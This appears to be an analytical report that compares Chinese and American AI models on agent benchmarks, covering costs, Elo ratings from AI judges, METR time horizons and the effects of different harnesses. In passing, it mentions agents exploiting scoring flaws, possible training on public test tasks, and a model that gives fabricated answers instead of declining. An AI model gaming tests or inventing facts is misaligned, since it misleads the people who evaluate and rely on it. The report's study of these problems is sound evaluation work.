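These prices make V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on long agent runs, where the model rereads a growing conversation at every step. The agent in the token-budget example writes 1,000 tokens and receives 1,500 at each step. Over 10 steps, it would cost about $0.08 with V4 Pro and $0.07 with GPT-5.4 mini. Over 100 steps, it would cost about $0.96 with V4 Pro and $1.56 with GPT-5.4 mini, a saving of 38%. These estimates assume that both models use the same number of tokens and that the service stores all the earlier input.

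CAISI's figures can't confirm this pattern. At most two of the seven benchmarks, SWE-bench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, involve long agent runs. CAISI left out PortBench because its cost method doesn't yet handle partial credit, and ARC-AGI-2 because of technical problems with the GPT-5.4 mini run. The comparison also counts only tasks that both models solved, but users pay for failed attempts too.

CAISI compared V4 Pro's cost with that of only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini, and its filter may have removed other good candidates. A model with a high price per token can still be cheap per task if it uses few tokens. GPT-5.5 at a lower reasoning setting might have been such a model, but CAISI gives no results for it. CAISI's method supports the claim that V4 Pro was usually cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini for similar work, but not that it was cheaper than every American option.

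### How far to trust a private test

Nobody outside CAISI can rerun PortBench, and DeepSeek has no score of its own to compare with CAISI's. CAISI said in May that it planned to publish an in-depth description of the benchmark, but its July report added only a short paragraph and the standard errors. CAISI could release a few retired tasks with full logs and keep the rest secret.

ARC-AGI-2 gives some reassurance about the PortBench results because CAISI didn't write it. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points and Opus 4.6 by 17, almost exactly the same gaps as on PortBench. Epoch AI's separate index of ability gives weaker support. V4 Pro scores 149.7 on it, compared with 154.7 for GPT-5.2 Pro and 157.9 for GPT-5.4 Pro, but the margins of error overlap, and the two GPT models are OpenAI's more expensive "Pro" versions.

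PortBench may also be less secret from American companies than from Chinese ones. For the July report, CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers but used cloud services to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's, which meant sending the tasks outside its own machines. Contracts may well forbid anyone to keep the tasks, and there is no evidence that anyone trained on them. CAISI could settle the question by publishing the contract terms.

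The closed models also had fewer restrictions than ordinary customers face. CAISI switched off the system-level safeguards on GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview for the July capability tests, and GPT-5.5's scores match those from May. Removing the safeguards makes the comparison a better measure of ability than Moonshot's tests, in which safeguards blocked some of its rivals' work. However, a customer might not get GPT-5.5's 71% on the cybersecurity challenges.

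The objection to the plain harness is more serious. CAISI says it used the same agent and token budgets for every model so that the results would be comparable. That is fair as a comparison, but a common harness can still suit one model better than another. On SWE-bench, V4 Pro scored nearly 7 points below DeepSeek's figure, while Opus 4.6 scored only one or two points below its figure in DeepSeek's table. CAISI's set-up may therefore have lowered V4 Pro's score by about 5 points relative to Opus's.

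The loss could be larger on longer tasks. CAISI allowed one million weighted tokens per PortBench attempt, twice its SWE-bench budget. The agent in the cost example would use up this budget after about 171 steps, while DeepSeek's own coding harness allows 500. A small change to the prompt can also affect scores. In July, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for its mathematics tests and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it.

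Better conditions could plausibly change V4 Pro's rank against Opus 4.6. If they added 10 points on PortBench, V4 Pro would be only 6 points behind Opus 4.6, but still 24 behind GPT-5.5. CAISI could measure the effect by doubling the budget and running V4 Pro in DeepSeek's harness, if DeepSeek agreed to share it.

### Kimi K3 on research mathematics

In July, Kimi K3 solved about 39% of the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models scored close to 90%. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* cites Epoch AI for these figures. This mathematics test is a separate check on K3's launch results, which put it close to the best closed models.

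FrontierMath gives the model one self-contained problem at a time, so it isn't an agent benchmark in the same sense as PortBench. The model can run Python code and use up to a million tokens, but it has to submit an answer once it reaches 660,000. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days. The top tier has 43 problems, 41 of them private. K3's score corresponds to 16 of the 41, and a score of 90% to about 37. The standard error on K3's score is nearly 8 points, so luck can't explain the gap of about 50 points between the two scores.

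OpenAI has access to some of the problems, which could in principle help its models. Epoch says only OpenAI has this access, so it can't account for Anthropic's high scores. In June 2026, Epoch corrected errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems, so earlier scores are a poor comparison for K3's.

A system built on K3 did even worse in a test by First Proof (2026), a non-profit that tests AI on research mathematics. In October it gave five systems ten problems and up to 24 hours each, with no human help. Thirty experts graded the anonymised solutions. GPT-6 Astra, used directly, solved seven for a total of $36. The best system, which combined many calls to Astra, solved nine for $1,888. The K3 system cost about $2,000 and solved none, and every answer it submitted contained major errors.

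The K3 result depends on the harness as well as the model, and K3 was almost three months old when it was compared with Astra. But the reviewers judged the system generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro from December 2025. First Proof received unrestricted donations from both OpenAI and Anthropic, which is a reason to look at its evidence. It has published the problems, solutions, referee reports and logs.

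Moonshot's choice of benchmarks fits the mathematics results well. Its launch list contained no serious mathematics, so a model that was weak at it would still have looked close to the frontier. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) suggests another explanation, that K3's weakness in mathematics and cybersecurity could mean Moonshot relied on distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of a more capable one. A commenter quoted by thezvi argues more specifically that Claude Fable 5 refuses cybersecurity tasks, so a model trained on its outputs would learn little about them. That might explain the cybersecurity gap but not the mathematics gap, because Fable 5 has no reason to refuse mathematics.

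K3 does well on some tests that Moonshot didn't design. It came first in a public ranking of web page designs by human preference, and thezvi calls its performance strong on AA-Briefcase, a private test of office work. It did poorly on a test of tax work from Surge AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers. *DAYJOB* lists K3 at 13.4%, V4 Pro at 6.9% and the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, at 38.3%. But Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 21.4%, close to GPT-6 Astra's 22.9%, so weak results on unfamiliar work aren't common to all Chinese models.

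## Ranking agents on office work by comparing their output

Artificial Analysis has AI judges compare two models' versions of the same office task, such as a market analysis or a board presentation. Such work can't be graded with hidden tests like those behind SWE-bench and PortBench, which check whether a program works. The results of the comparisons are converted into Elo ratings. By these ratings, Kimi K3 was close to the best closed models in July 2026. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, was level with the leader on public tasks in late November but clearly behind on private ones.

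### What the agents have to do

In 𝜏²-Bench Telecom, the agent works for a phone company, and a second AI model plays a customer with a problem such as broken mobile data. The agent can fix some things itself but has to talk the customer through others. A program then checks whether the phone works. Artificial Analysis replaced this test in June 2026 with a banking version, in which the agent has to search about 700 policy documents.

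In AutomationBench-AA, the agent carries out an office workflow across simulated versions of products such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. It has to discover the right commands for each product, and some of the records it finds are irrelevant or misleading. Zapier, which sells workflow automation, built the tasks and nearly 12,000 automatic checks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026). Some checks are objectives the agent has to achieve, and others are guardrails, business rules it must not break. If the agent breaks any guardrail, it scores zero for the task. Otherwise, its score is the percentage of objectives it completed.

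GDPval-AA uses 220 public tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI dataset that covers 44 occupations. In one example from Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, the agent is the sound technician for a touring band. It receives a description of the five musicians' microphones, monitors and instruments and must produce a one-page PDF of the stage with icons and numbered lists of inputs and outputs. The agent can run code and search the web. A judge then sees the task, any reference files and two anonymous submissions, and picks the better one.

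AA-Briefcase, a private benchmark, comes closest to the long jobs that developers advertise. Its 91 tasks belong to four business projects, each of which runs over several simulated weeks. The thousands of source files include spreadsheets, emails and interview transcripts. The agent has no internet access, and may have to find requirements scattered across these files and turn them into a memo or a presentation. AI judges apply a list of pass-or-fail checks to each submission and compare it with another model's on quality of analysis and presentation.

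| Test | Tasks | What the agent must produce | Grader | Limit per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 𝜏²-Bench Telecom | 114, three runs each | A solved customer problem | Program | 100 steps |
| AutomationBench-AA | 657, private | Correct data in the simulated apps | Program | 50 turns |
| GDPval-AA v2.1 | 220, public | Files such as documents and spreadsheets | AI judges, by comparison | 250 turns |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 91, private | Files such as memos and presentations | AI judges, by checks and comparison | 500 turns |

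A turn is one reply from the model, which can contain several tool calls. On AutomationBench-AA, GPT-5.5 averaged 49 calls over 25 turns and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 35 calls over 14. The telecom and AutomationBench runs are too short to test Moonshot's claim of 200 to 300 consecutive tool calls. AA-Briefcase allows runs that long, but its score doesn't depend on how many calls the agent makes.

AA-Briefcase is also less of a long-horizon test than its multi-week projects suggest. The agent does each task in a separate run and never sees its own earlier work. For later weeks, Artificial Analysis may supply standard reference files in place of that work, so a mistake in week one can't affect week three. This makes the scores easier to compare, but it removes much of the difficulty of long projects, where errors compound. The test is better evidence that an agent can find and use information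 in many files than that it can keep a project on track for weeks.

### How comparisons become a rating

An Elo rating is a score fitted so that the difference between two ratings predicts how often one side wins. On the conventional scale, a model *d* points above its opponent has this expected win rate:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A model with the same rating as its opponent has an expected win rate of 50%. A 100-point lead raises that to 64%, and a 400-point lead raises it to 91%. The win rates in this section assume that Artificial Analysis uses the conventional 400-point scale. A different scale would change the percentages but not the order of the models.

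Only differences between ratings matter, so the company has to fix one point on the scale, and it has moved that point. GDPval-AA v2 fixed human experts at 1000, while v2.1, released in September 2026, fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* explains that the first version used only Gemini 3 Pro as a judge. Version 2 introduced a panel of three models from different companies and gave agents more turns. Ratings from different versions therefore can't be compared.

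### Kimi K2 Thinking and Kimi K3

In November 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93% on 𝜏²-Bench Telecom, the highest score that Artificial Analysis had measured. GPT-5 Codex and MiniMax M2 came next with 87%, according to *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques*. The six-point lead amounts to about seven of the 114 tasks, so it could be due to chance. The result still supports Moonshot's claim that the model used tools about as well as the best closed models, at least in short customer service conversations. K2 Thinking also ranked second on Artificial Analysis's Agentic Index, but that ranking adds little evidence because it comes mostly from this one score.

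An outside tester's score for M2 matches the 87 that MiniMax had reported on 𝜏²-Bench with the model's earlier reasoning kept. The match supports MiniMax's claim if both figures cover the same part of the benchmark.

Kimi K3's results came out on 17 July 2026, the day after its release. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it a rating of 1668 on GDPval-AA v2, which implies these win rates:

| Opponent | Opponent's rating | K3's expected win rate |
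|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1760 | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1600 | 60% |
| GLM-5.2 | 1514 | 71% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1494 | 73% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1190 | 94% |

These ratings fit what Moonshot said at launch, when it reported that K3 beat Opus 4.8 on most benchmarks and acknowledged that it trailed Fable 5. K3's lead over Opus 4.8 is modest, since judges would still prefer Opus 4.8's work on about two tasks in five. Its improvement over K2.6 is much clearer.

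K3 did even better on the private tests. It came second on AA-Briefcase with 1547, behind Fable 5 and 732 points above K2.6. It came first on AutomationBench-AA with 53%. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 had led that test 11 days earlier with 48.6% and 48.5%, and the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, had scored 27.8%.

K3's lead over Fable 5 on AutomationBench-AA is probably real. Each model does each task once, and the standard error on a score is at most two points. Anthropic's safeguards also passed about 18% of Fable 5's tasks to Opus 4.8. To reach 53% without these fallbacks, Fable 5 would have needed to score about 24 points higher on the affected tasks, which is a large difference but a possible one. The fallbacks don't affect K3's lead over Opus 4.8.

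By late November, Gemini 4 Neon had taken first place with 79.3%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA*. Gemini 4 Carbon completed 94% of the objectives but scored 77.8%, because an agent that breaks even one guardrail gets no credit for that task. The stricter score is more useful to a company that wants to let an agent handle its customer records unsupervised.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro on public and private tasks

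In Moonshot's own figures, K3.1 Pro is about level with Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis found the same on the public GDPval-AA tasks, where K3.1 Pro was 10 points behind, well within the margins of error of about 27 points on each rating. On the private tasks in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, it was 124 points behind, which corresponds to a 33% win rate against Opus 5.5.

The table shows ratings from late November and early December 2026. Each Claude and Muse model ran at its maximum reasoning effort, and the numbers in brackets are differences from Opus 5.5.

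| Model | GDPval-AA v2.1 (public) | AA-Briefcase v1.1 (private) | Change in the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1838 (−28) | 1811 (+15) | +43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1866 | 1796 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1830 (−36) | 1781 (−15) | +21 |
| Meta Muse Wonder Full | 1857 (−9) | 1729 (−67) | −58 |
| Alibaba Qwen4 Max | 1809 (−57) | 1685 (−111) | −54 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1856 (−10) | 1672 (−124) | −114 |
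| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1767 (−99) | 1669 (−127) | −28 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1730 (−136) | 1653 (−143) | −7 |

K3.1 Pro loses the most on the private test. It drops 114 points, with a standard error of roughly 20, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Moonshot may have trained the model on the public GDPval tasks or on close imitations of them. The tasks are easy to download, and every developer had a reason to do well on GDPval-AA because it had been part of Artificial Analysis's well-known Intelligence Index since January.

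But the two tests also measure different skills. GDPval tasks are self-contained, while AA-Briefcase tasks require an agent to search the large, messy file collection of a longer project. Claude models may be better at this. Muse Wonder Full, an American model, also loses ground against Opus 5.5, so the pattern isn't limited to Chinese developers. K3's strong results on two private tests in July are another reason not to assume that Moonshot's models do well only on public tasks.

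OpenAI could help settle the question. GDPval contains 1,320 tasks, of which 220 are public, according to LabIndex, a site that catalogues benchmarks. If K3.1 Pro did much worse against Opus 5.5 on the other 1,100 tasks than on the public ones, the likely reason would be training on the public tasks. OpenAI competes with both companies, so an outside tester would have to run the comparison.

AA-Briefcase isn't fully secret from Moonshot either. Artificial Analysis tested K3 through Moonshot's own service, so the private tasks passed through its servers three months before K3.1 Pro came out. There is no evidence that Moonshot used them. If it had, K3.1 Pro should have done better on AA-Briefcase than on GDPval-AA, but it did worse.

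Moonshot's claim also held up on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 command-line tasks. Moonshot reported 65.7% for K3.1 Pro and Artificial Analysis measured 67.2%, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The difference is one task. Artificial Analysis runs this test in mini-SWE-agent, the small public harness also used for the SWE-bench leaderboard, so its score doesn't depend on a private Moonshot harness.

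### DeepSeek and MiniMax

DeepSeek has one strong result, a rating of 1746 on GDPval-AA v2.1 for the October revision of V4.1 Flash, called 1017. That is statistically tied with Opus 5, at 1730, and implies a 33% chance of beating Opus 5.5 in a head-to-head comparison. The scale is fixed by setting the original September version at 1600, so the revision should beat it 70% of the time.

In September, DeepSeek reported that V4.1 Flash had scored slightly higher than Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. On office work, the September version should win only about 32% of its comparisons with Opus 5. The two results are compatible because command-line tasks need different skills, but a buyer who took DeepSeek's figure as a sign of general parity would have been wrong until the October revision.

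The evidence for V4 Pro is older and weaker. LLM Stats' *GDPval-AA*, a page on a site that collects scores, lists it at 1554 on an early version of the test, behind Claude Opus 4.6 at 1606. Those ratings imply a win rate of about 43% against Opus 4.6, which is consistent with DeepSeek's claim to be close to that model. However, the 1554 rating may come from DeepSeek's own materials. It also can't be compared with GPT-5.5's 1494 in the K3 results, which is from v2 of the test.

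DeepSeek V4's result on AutomationBench-AA was weaker. Artificial Analysis included V4 in the July launch and named GLM-5.2 as the leading open-weight model, so V4 can't have scored more than GLM-5.2's 27.8%. Opus 4.8 scored at least 20 points more than V4.

MiniMax's newer models, M2.5 and M3, are the hardest to rank. Neither appears in the top 15 on GDPval-AA v2.1 or AA-Briefcase v1.1, and nor does DeepSeek V4 Pro. If Artificial Analysis tested them, they scored no higher than 1730 on GDPval-AA and 1653 on AA-Briefcase, which could still be respectable. Artificial Analysis ranked DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 ahead of the larger M3, as Willison (2026) noted in *9 posts tagged “artificial-analysis”*, but that ranking covers general ability and is little evidence of how well M3 works as an agent. These tests therefore give almost no support to MiniMax's claims for M2.5 and M3, but they don't contradict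 them.

### Can AI judges recognise good work?

Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash judged the submissions for the late-2026 ratings, with one of them deciding each comparison. The judges can make random errors, or they can share a preference that an employer wouldn't have.

Random judging errors make models look more alike. Suppose one model's work is better than another's 60% of the time, and a judge recognises the better work 75% of the time. The first model then wins 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 55% of the comparisons. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis switched to Crowd-BT, a statistical model that estimates how reliable the judges are and corrects for their errors. K3's July ratings don't have this correction, so the real differences between K3 and its rivals may be somewhat larger than those ratings show.

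A preference shared by the judges is a bigger problem because more comparisons don't remove it. GDPval-AA v2 gave human experts a score of 1000. At K3's score, that would mean its work beats a professional's 98% of the time, which is hard to believe. The formula may be unreliable over such a large difference, but the judges may also prefer the way AI models write and format documents. Human professionals could check for that preference by comparing a sample of the same submissions without knowing who made them.

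LabIndex gives some idea of how well such a check might go. OpenAI's experimental AI grader for GDPval agreed with human experts 66% of the time, nearly as often as the experts agreed with each other (71%). But this grader isn't the panel that Artificial Analysis uses, and an average agreement rate can hide a consistent preference for attractive documents.

AA-Briefcase handles presentation better than GDPval-AA because it scores presentation separately. In GDPval-AA, a judge gives one verdict on the whole submission, so a reader can't tell how much appearance contributed. On AA-Briefcase, K3 almost matched Fable 5 on the pass-or-fail checks and on analysis, while GPT-5.6 Sol had the best presentation, so K3's second place isn't due to how its work looked.

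The judges might also favour models from their own companies, and none comes from a Chinese company. If the Claude judge raised Claude models' win rates by 15 percentage points and decided a third of the comparisons, their overall win rates would rise by five points, or about 35 Elo points in a close contest. Correcting for a bias of that size would put K3.1 Pro ahead of Opus 5.5 on GDPval-AA, but would close less than a third of the gap on AA-Briefcase. Artificial Analysis found minimal bias of this kind in a different panel, which grades legal work. However, that panel judges separate criteria, which leaves less room for taste than choosing between two outputs.

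Invented facts may be the most serious weakness for office work. The judges who apply AA-Briefcase's pass-or-fail checks see the submission but not the source files it cites, so they could miss a false statement that no check covers. K3 tends to guess. Of the questions it didn't answer correctly in a separate test of factual knowledge, it gave a wrong answer to 51% instead of declining to answer, up from 39% for K2.6. For its legal test, Artificial Analysis now checks every document against its sources and gives no credit for work that contains a serious fabrication. Applying the same rule to AA-Briefcase would be a useful test of K3.1 Pro.

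### Tokens and cost per task

A low price per token doesn't guarantee a low cost per task. K2 Thinking used 140 million tokens on the Intelligence Index tests, about two and a half times as many as DeepSeek V3.2, and cost $356 to run on Moonshot's standard service. Artificial Analysis calculated that this was nine times the cost of DeepSeek V3.2, and that GPT-5 cost 2.5 times as much as K2 Thinking, which works out to about $890.

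K2 Thinking's standard service was cheap but very slow, at about eight tokens per second. At that speed, an agent would need an hour and three quarters just to write 50,000 tokens. Moonshot's faster service cut that to about 17 minutes, but running the same tests on it cost $1,172, roughly 30% more than running them on GPT-5.

K3 uses tokens more efficiently, but Moonshot raised the price. The model needed about 132 million output tokens for the July version of the index, compared with 166 million for K2.6. Over the same period, the price of a million output tokens went from $4 to $15, so the total spent on output roughly tripled. These are the average costs per task from July 2026:

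| Model | Average cost per task |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $1.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $1.04 |
| Kimi K3 | $0.94 |
| GLM-5.2 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.04 |

K3 cost about half as much as Opus 4.8, the closed model with the closest GDPval-AA rating, but only 10% less than Sol. V4 Pro cost less than a twentieth as much as K3. These costs are averages across exam questions as well as agent runs, so a long piece of office work would cost more. On AutomationBench-AA alone, DeepSeek V4 cost less than five cents per task, while Opus 4.8 cost nearly $1.50.

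For many employers, the success rate will matter more than these prices. If a worker who costs $30 an hour spends ten minutes repairing a failed task, each failure costs $5. Paying 90 cents more per task for K3 than for V4 Pro is worthwhile if K3 succeeds at least 18 percentage points more often. V4 Pro's lower price is a real advantage on easy tasks that both models can do, or on work that a program can check.

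## Measuring how long a task the models can finish

METR measures how long a task an agent can handle, which an Elo rating based on judges' preferences does not show. Its measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, at which it expects a model to succeed half the time. On METR's first set of tasks, Kimi K2 Thinking had a time horizon of about an hour, less than half of GPT-5's. There is no known time horizon for Kimi K3. The closest substitute is a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. K3 completed it in one of ten attempts.

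### How METR turns test results into a task length

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) describe the original version of the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They put together 170 tasks that take a person anywhere from one second to 30 hours. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes about three seconds. Fixing a faulty input file for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Working out how to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and making a trading simulator run 30 times faster on a graphics chip takes eight hours.

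METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of these tasks, and recorded more than 800 attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. METR ignores failed attempts, which probably makes some hard tasks look shorter than they are. Its researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable human times.

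The agent then attempts every task several times, about eight in the original paper and six in METR's current procedure. METR counts each run as a success or a failure. If a task gives a partial score, METR sets a pass mark based on human performance. Reviewers also look for runs in which the agent exploited a scoring flaw, and re-score them if necessary.

Next, METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time:

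*p* = σ(*β* × (ln *h* − ln *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the task's length, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The same formula is easier to read in terms of odds:

odds of success = (*h* / *t*)^*β*

When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the odds of success are 1 to 1, a 50% chance. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is *h* divided by 4^(1/*β*). Doubling a task's length reduces the odds by the same factor whether the task grows from 10 minutes to 20 or from five hours to ten.

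To estimate the uncertainty, METR fits the curve again to each of 10,000 new random samples of its task families, tasks and runs. The confidence interval is the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. These intervals are wide. One of the method's main authors, writing for METR (2026), said he had no idea whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon was three and a half hours or six and a half.

### Human time, running time and tool calls

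A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write the code in one go. An agent can also run for much longer than its horizon. MiniMax's M3 spent 24 hours speeding up its matrix code, but placing that job on METR's scale would require timing a skilled engineer making the same improvement.

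The number of tool calls doesn't enter the formula either. An agent might finish a two-hour task in 20 calls, or make 300 calls on a ten-minute task and fail. METR's result for K2 Thinking therefore tests whether the model can finish long tasks, not Moonshot's step count.

The people METR times are also new to the code they work on. When METR compared its contractors with the regular maintainers of its own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix the same issues. At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor an hour would take a maintainer between 3 and 12 minutes. The comparison covered a small set of fixes, but a company whose engineers know their code well should still expect an agent with a one-hour horizon to replace much less than an hour of their work.

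Horizons vary even more between kinds of work. METR found that horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through a desktop program, were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software work. It also found that models do worse on messy tasks, where feedback is unclear or the agent has to find information itself, than on tidy tasks of the same length. The K2 Thinking result covers well-specified technical work and doesn't carry over to the office projects in AA-Briefcase.

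### Kimi K2 Thinking's time horizon

METR's *Progress Report* (2025) confirms that METR tested K2 Thinking. METR added the result on 19 November 2025, 13 days after the model's release, according to its public log. Neither source includes the number. A secondary table of METR's results lists K2 Thinking at 58 minutes for 50% success and 12 minutes for 80%, with Novita AI as the provider. The table is probably reliable, because it agrees with METR's published figures for all ten models that have a first-suite result in both places.

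The table below uses only the first suite. The intervals come from METR. The 80% horizons, and the 50% horizons of models without an interval, come from the secondary table.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 50 min to 21 h 8 min | 27 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 h 53 min | 1 h 21 min to 6 h 51 min | 32 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 18 min | 1 h 8 min to 4 h 41 min | 27 min |
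| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 h 2 min | 59 min to 4 h 12 min | 21 min |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 58 min | – | 12 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 28 min to 1 h 34 min | 15 min |
| gpt-oss-120b | 45 min | – | 7 min |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 32 min | – | 4 min |
| DeepSeek V3 | 18 min | – | 4 min |

No published interval for K2 Thinking was found, but it should be close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, which runs from about half an hour to an hour and a half. The two models have almost the same horizon, and METR tested both on the same suite.

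GPT-5's horizon is 2.4 times as long as K2 Thinking's, and Opus 4.5's is five times as long. CAISI's tests from the same month also found K2 Thinking weaker as an agent than GPT-5. By contrast, Moonshot's launch table showed K2 Thinking beating GPT-5 on three of four agent benchmarks.

K2 Thinking's probable interval overlaps with GPT-5's, so chance could account for some of the difference. If the errors in the two estimates were independent, the gap would be about 1.8 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. But Kwa and colleagues found that models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73. A suite with too many easy tasks would raise every model's horizon, and much of that error cancels out when comparing two models. So GPT-5 was very probably ahead, though the size of its lead is uncertain.

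*How to game the METR plot*, a more sceptical critique, argues against comparing open and closed models on the first suite because only 14 of its tasks take between one and four hours. Its example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded on roughly 60% of tasks between one and two hours long but on none between two and four, and the fitted curve gave it a horizon of 59 minutes. K2 Thinking's horizon falls just below the one-to-four-hour range and GPT-5's falls inside it. A few unusual tasks could therefore change the ratio between them considerably, so "2.4 times" is not a precise figure. The objection is weaker for the comparison with Opus 4.5, because K2 Thinking's probable interval ends before Opus 4.5's begins.

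The provider may also have lowered K2 Thinking's score a little, since 3.5% of Novita's tool calls were malformed in Moonshot's test that month. METR later changed its test software, which gives some sense of how much the set-up can matter. On the same tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. K2 Thinking's would have to rise from 58 minutes to 138 to match GPT-5's, a much larger change than either. A serious serving fault could have an effect that large, but nothing suggests METR's test had one.

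The two horizons for each model are enough to work out its predicted success rate at any length:

| Task length | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77% | 87% | 85% |
| 1 hour | 49% | 67% | 71% |
| 2 hours | 35% | 53% | 63% |
| 8 hours | 13% | 26% | 43% |

K2 Thinking is only 8 to 10 points behind Opus 4.5 on 15-minute tasks, but Opus 4.5 is about three times as likely to succeed on eight-hour tasks. Someone who tried K2 Thinking on short jobs could reasonably find it close to the best closed models, and then be disappointed on long ones.

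The predictions for short tasks are less reliable than they look. METR fits only two numbers per model, so it can't adjust the short and long ends of the curve separately. If a model improves on very long tasks, the whole curve becomes flatter, which can lower its 80% horizon even if it does no worse on short tasks. That may be why Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 have the same 80% horizon of 27 minutes. K2 Thinking could therefore trail Opus 4.5 on short tasks by more than the curves show.

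Even an 80% success rate is too low for work where mistakes are serious and hard to spot. METR suggests that some such tasks need a success rate of 98% or more before automation is worthwhile. METR can't measure a 99% horizon for any model, because that would take about 300 very different tasks at each length and almost no scoring errors.

### DeepSeek's early results and the models without a measurement

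METR tested DeepSeek's models three times in the first half of 2025. In February, its *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) put V3 level with the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but behind the later version and OpenAI's o1. In March, its *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) found R1 only marginally better than V3 and roughly level with the best models of September 2024. In June, METR concluded that the newest DeepSeek models were similar to the best models of late 2024.

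METR ran V3 and R1 through an outside provider. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists all three DeepSeek studies as having no company involvement, and its studies of GPT-5 and other OpenAI models as partnerships. The DeepSeek results are therefore independent of the developer, but DeepSeek's engineers weren't there to point out a wrong setting. METR also checked for contaminated training data, a common suspicion, and found that it didn't explain V3's score on the science questions in GPQA.

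These studies are now mostly of historical interest. DeepSeek didn't combine thinking with tool use until V3.2, so the DeepSeek models METR tested lacked the feature that the company's later claims about agents depend on.

In January 2026, METR introduced a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. Of these, 31 take a person at least eight hours, up from 14 in the first suite. According to louismegatron, a forum writer who worked with METR's data, METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured on the first suite, and none of those 14 was Chinese. METR added no Chinese models between then and 8 May 2026, according to its log.

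METR says it left models out because they were no longer available, needed major changes to the harness, or were so far behind the best models at release that they were unlikely to affect the overall trend. It doesn't say which reason applied to K2 Thinking, but the third seems most likely, since the model's weights are public and it was built to call tools.

K2 Thinking's 58-minute horizon was measured on the old suite, so it isn't directly comparable with the figures for 2026 models, which come from the new one. The change of suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 7%. Increases of 7% to 55% would put K2 Thinking's horizon between 62 and 90 minutes.

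Testing K3 or V4 Pro on the new suite would be the most useful next step, and METR could run the public weights without the developers' help. But METR warns that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with this suite, and only 5 of the 31 longest tasks have measured human times. The suite could show clearly that K3 was well behind the best closed models, but it might be unable to rank them if K3 was close.

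### Can two cheap runs replace one expensive run?

A cheap model doesn't have to succeed at the first attempt. louismegatron argued that Chinese open models could match closed ones on METR's tasks by running twice, and would still cost less. If each run succeeds with probability *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance *r* that at least one of *n* runs succeeds is:

*r* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

According to the fitted curves, GPT-5 has a 50% chance of completing a task of 2 hours 18 minutes, and K2 Thinking has a 32% chance. With two independent runs, K2 Thinking's chance of succeeding at least once would rise to 53%. Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of completing a task of 4 hours 49 minutes. K2 Thinking has a 20% chance per run on a task of that length, and would need four independent runs for its chance of at least one success to pass 50%.

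The argument is right about price. Running GPT-5 through Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index cost more than twice as much as running K2 Thinking, so two passes with K2 Thinking would have cost less.

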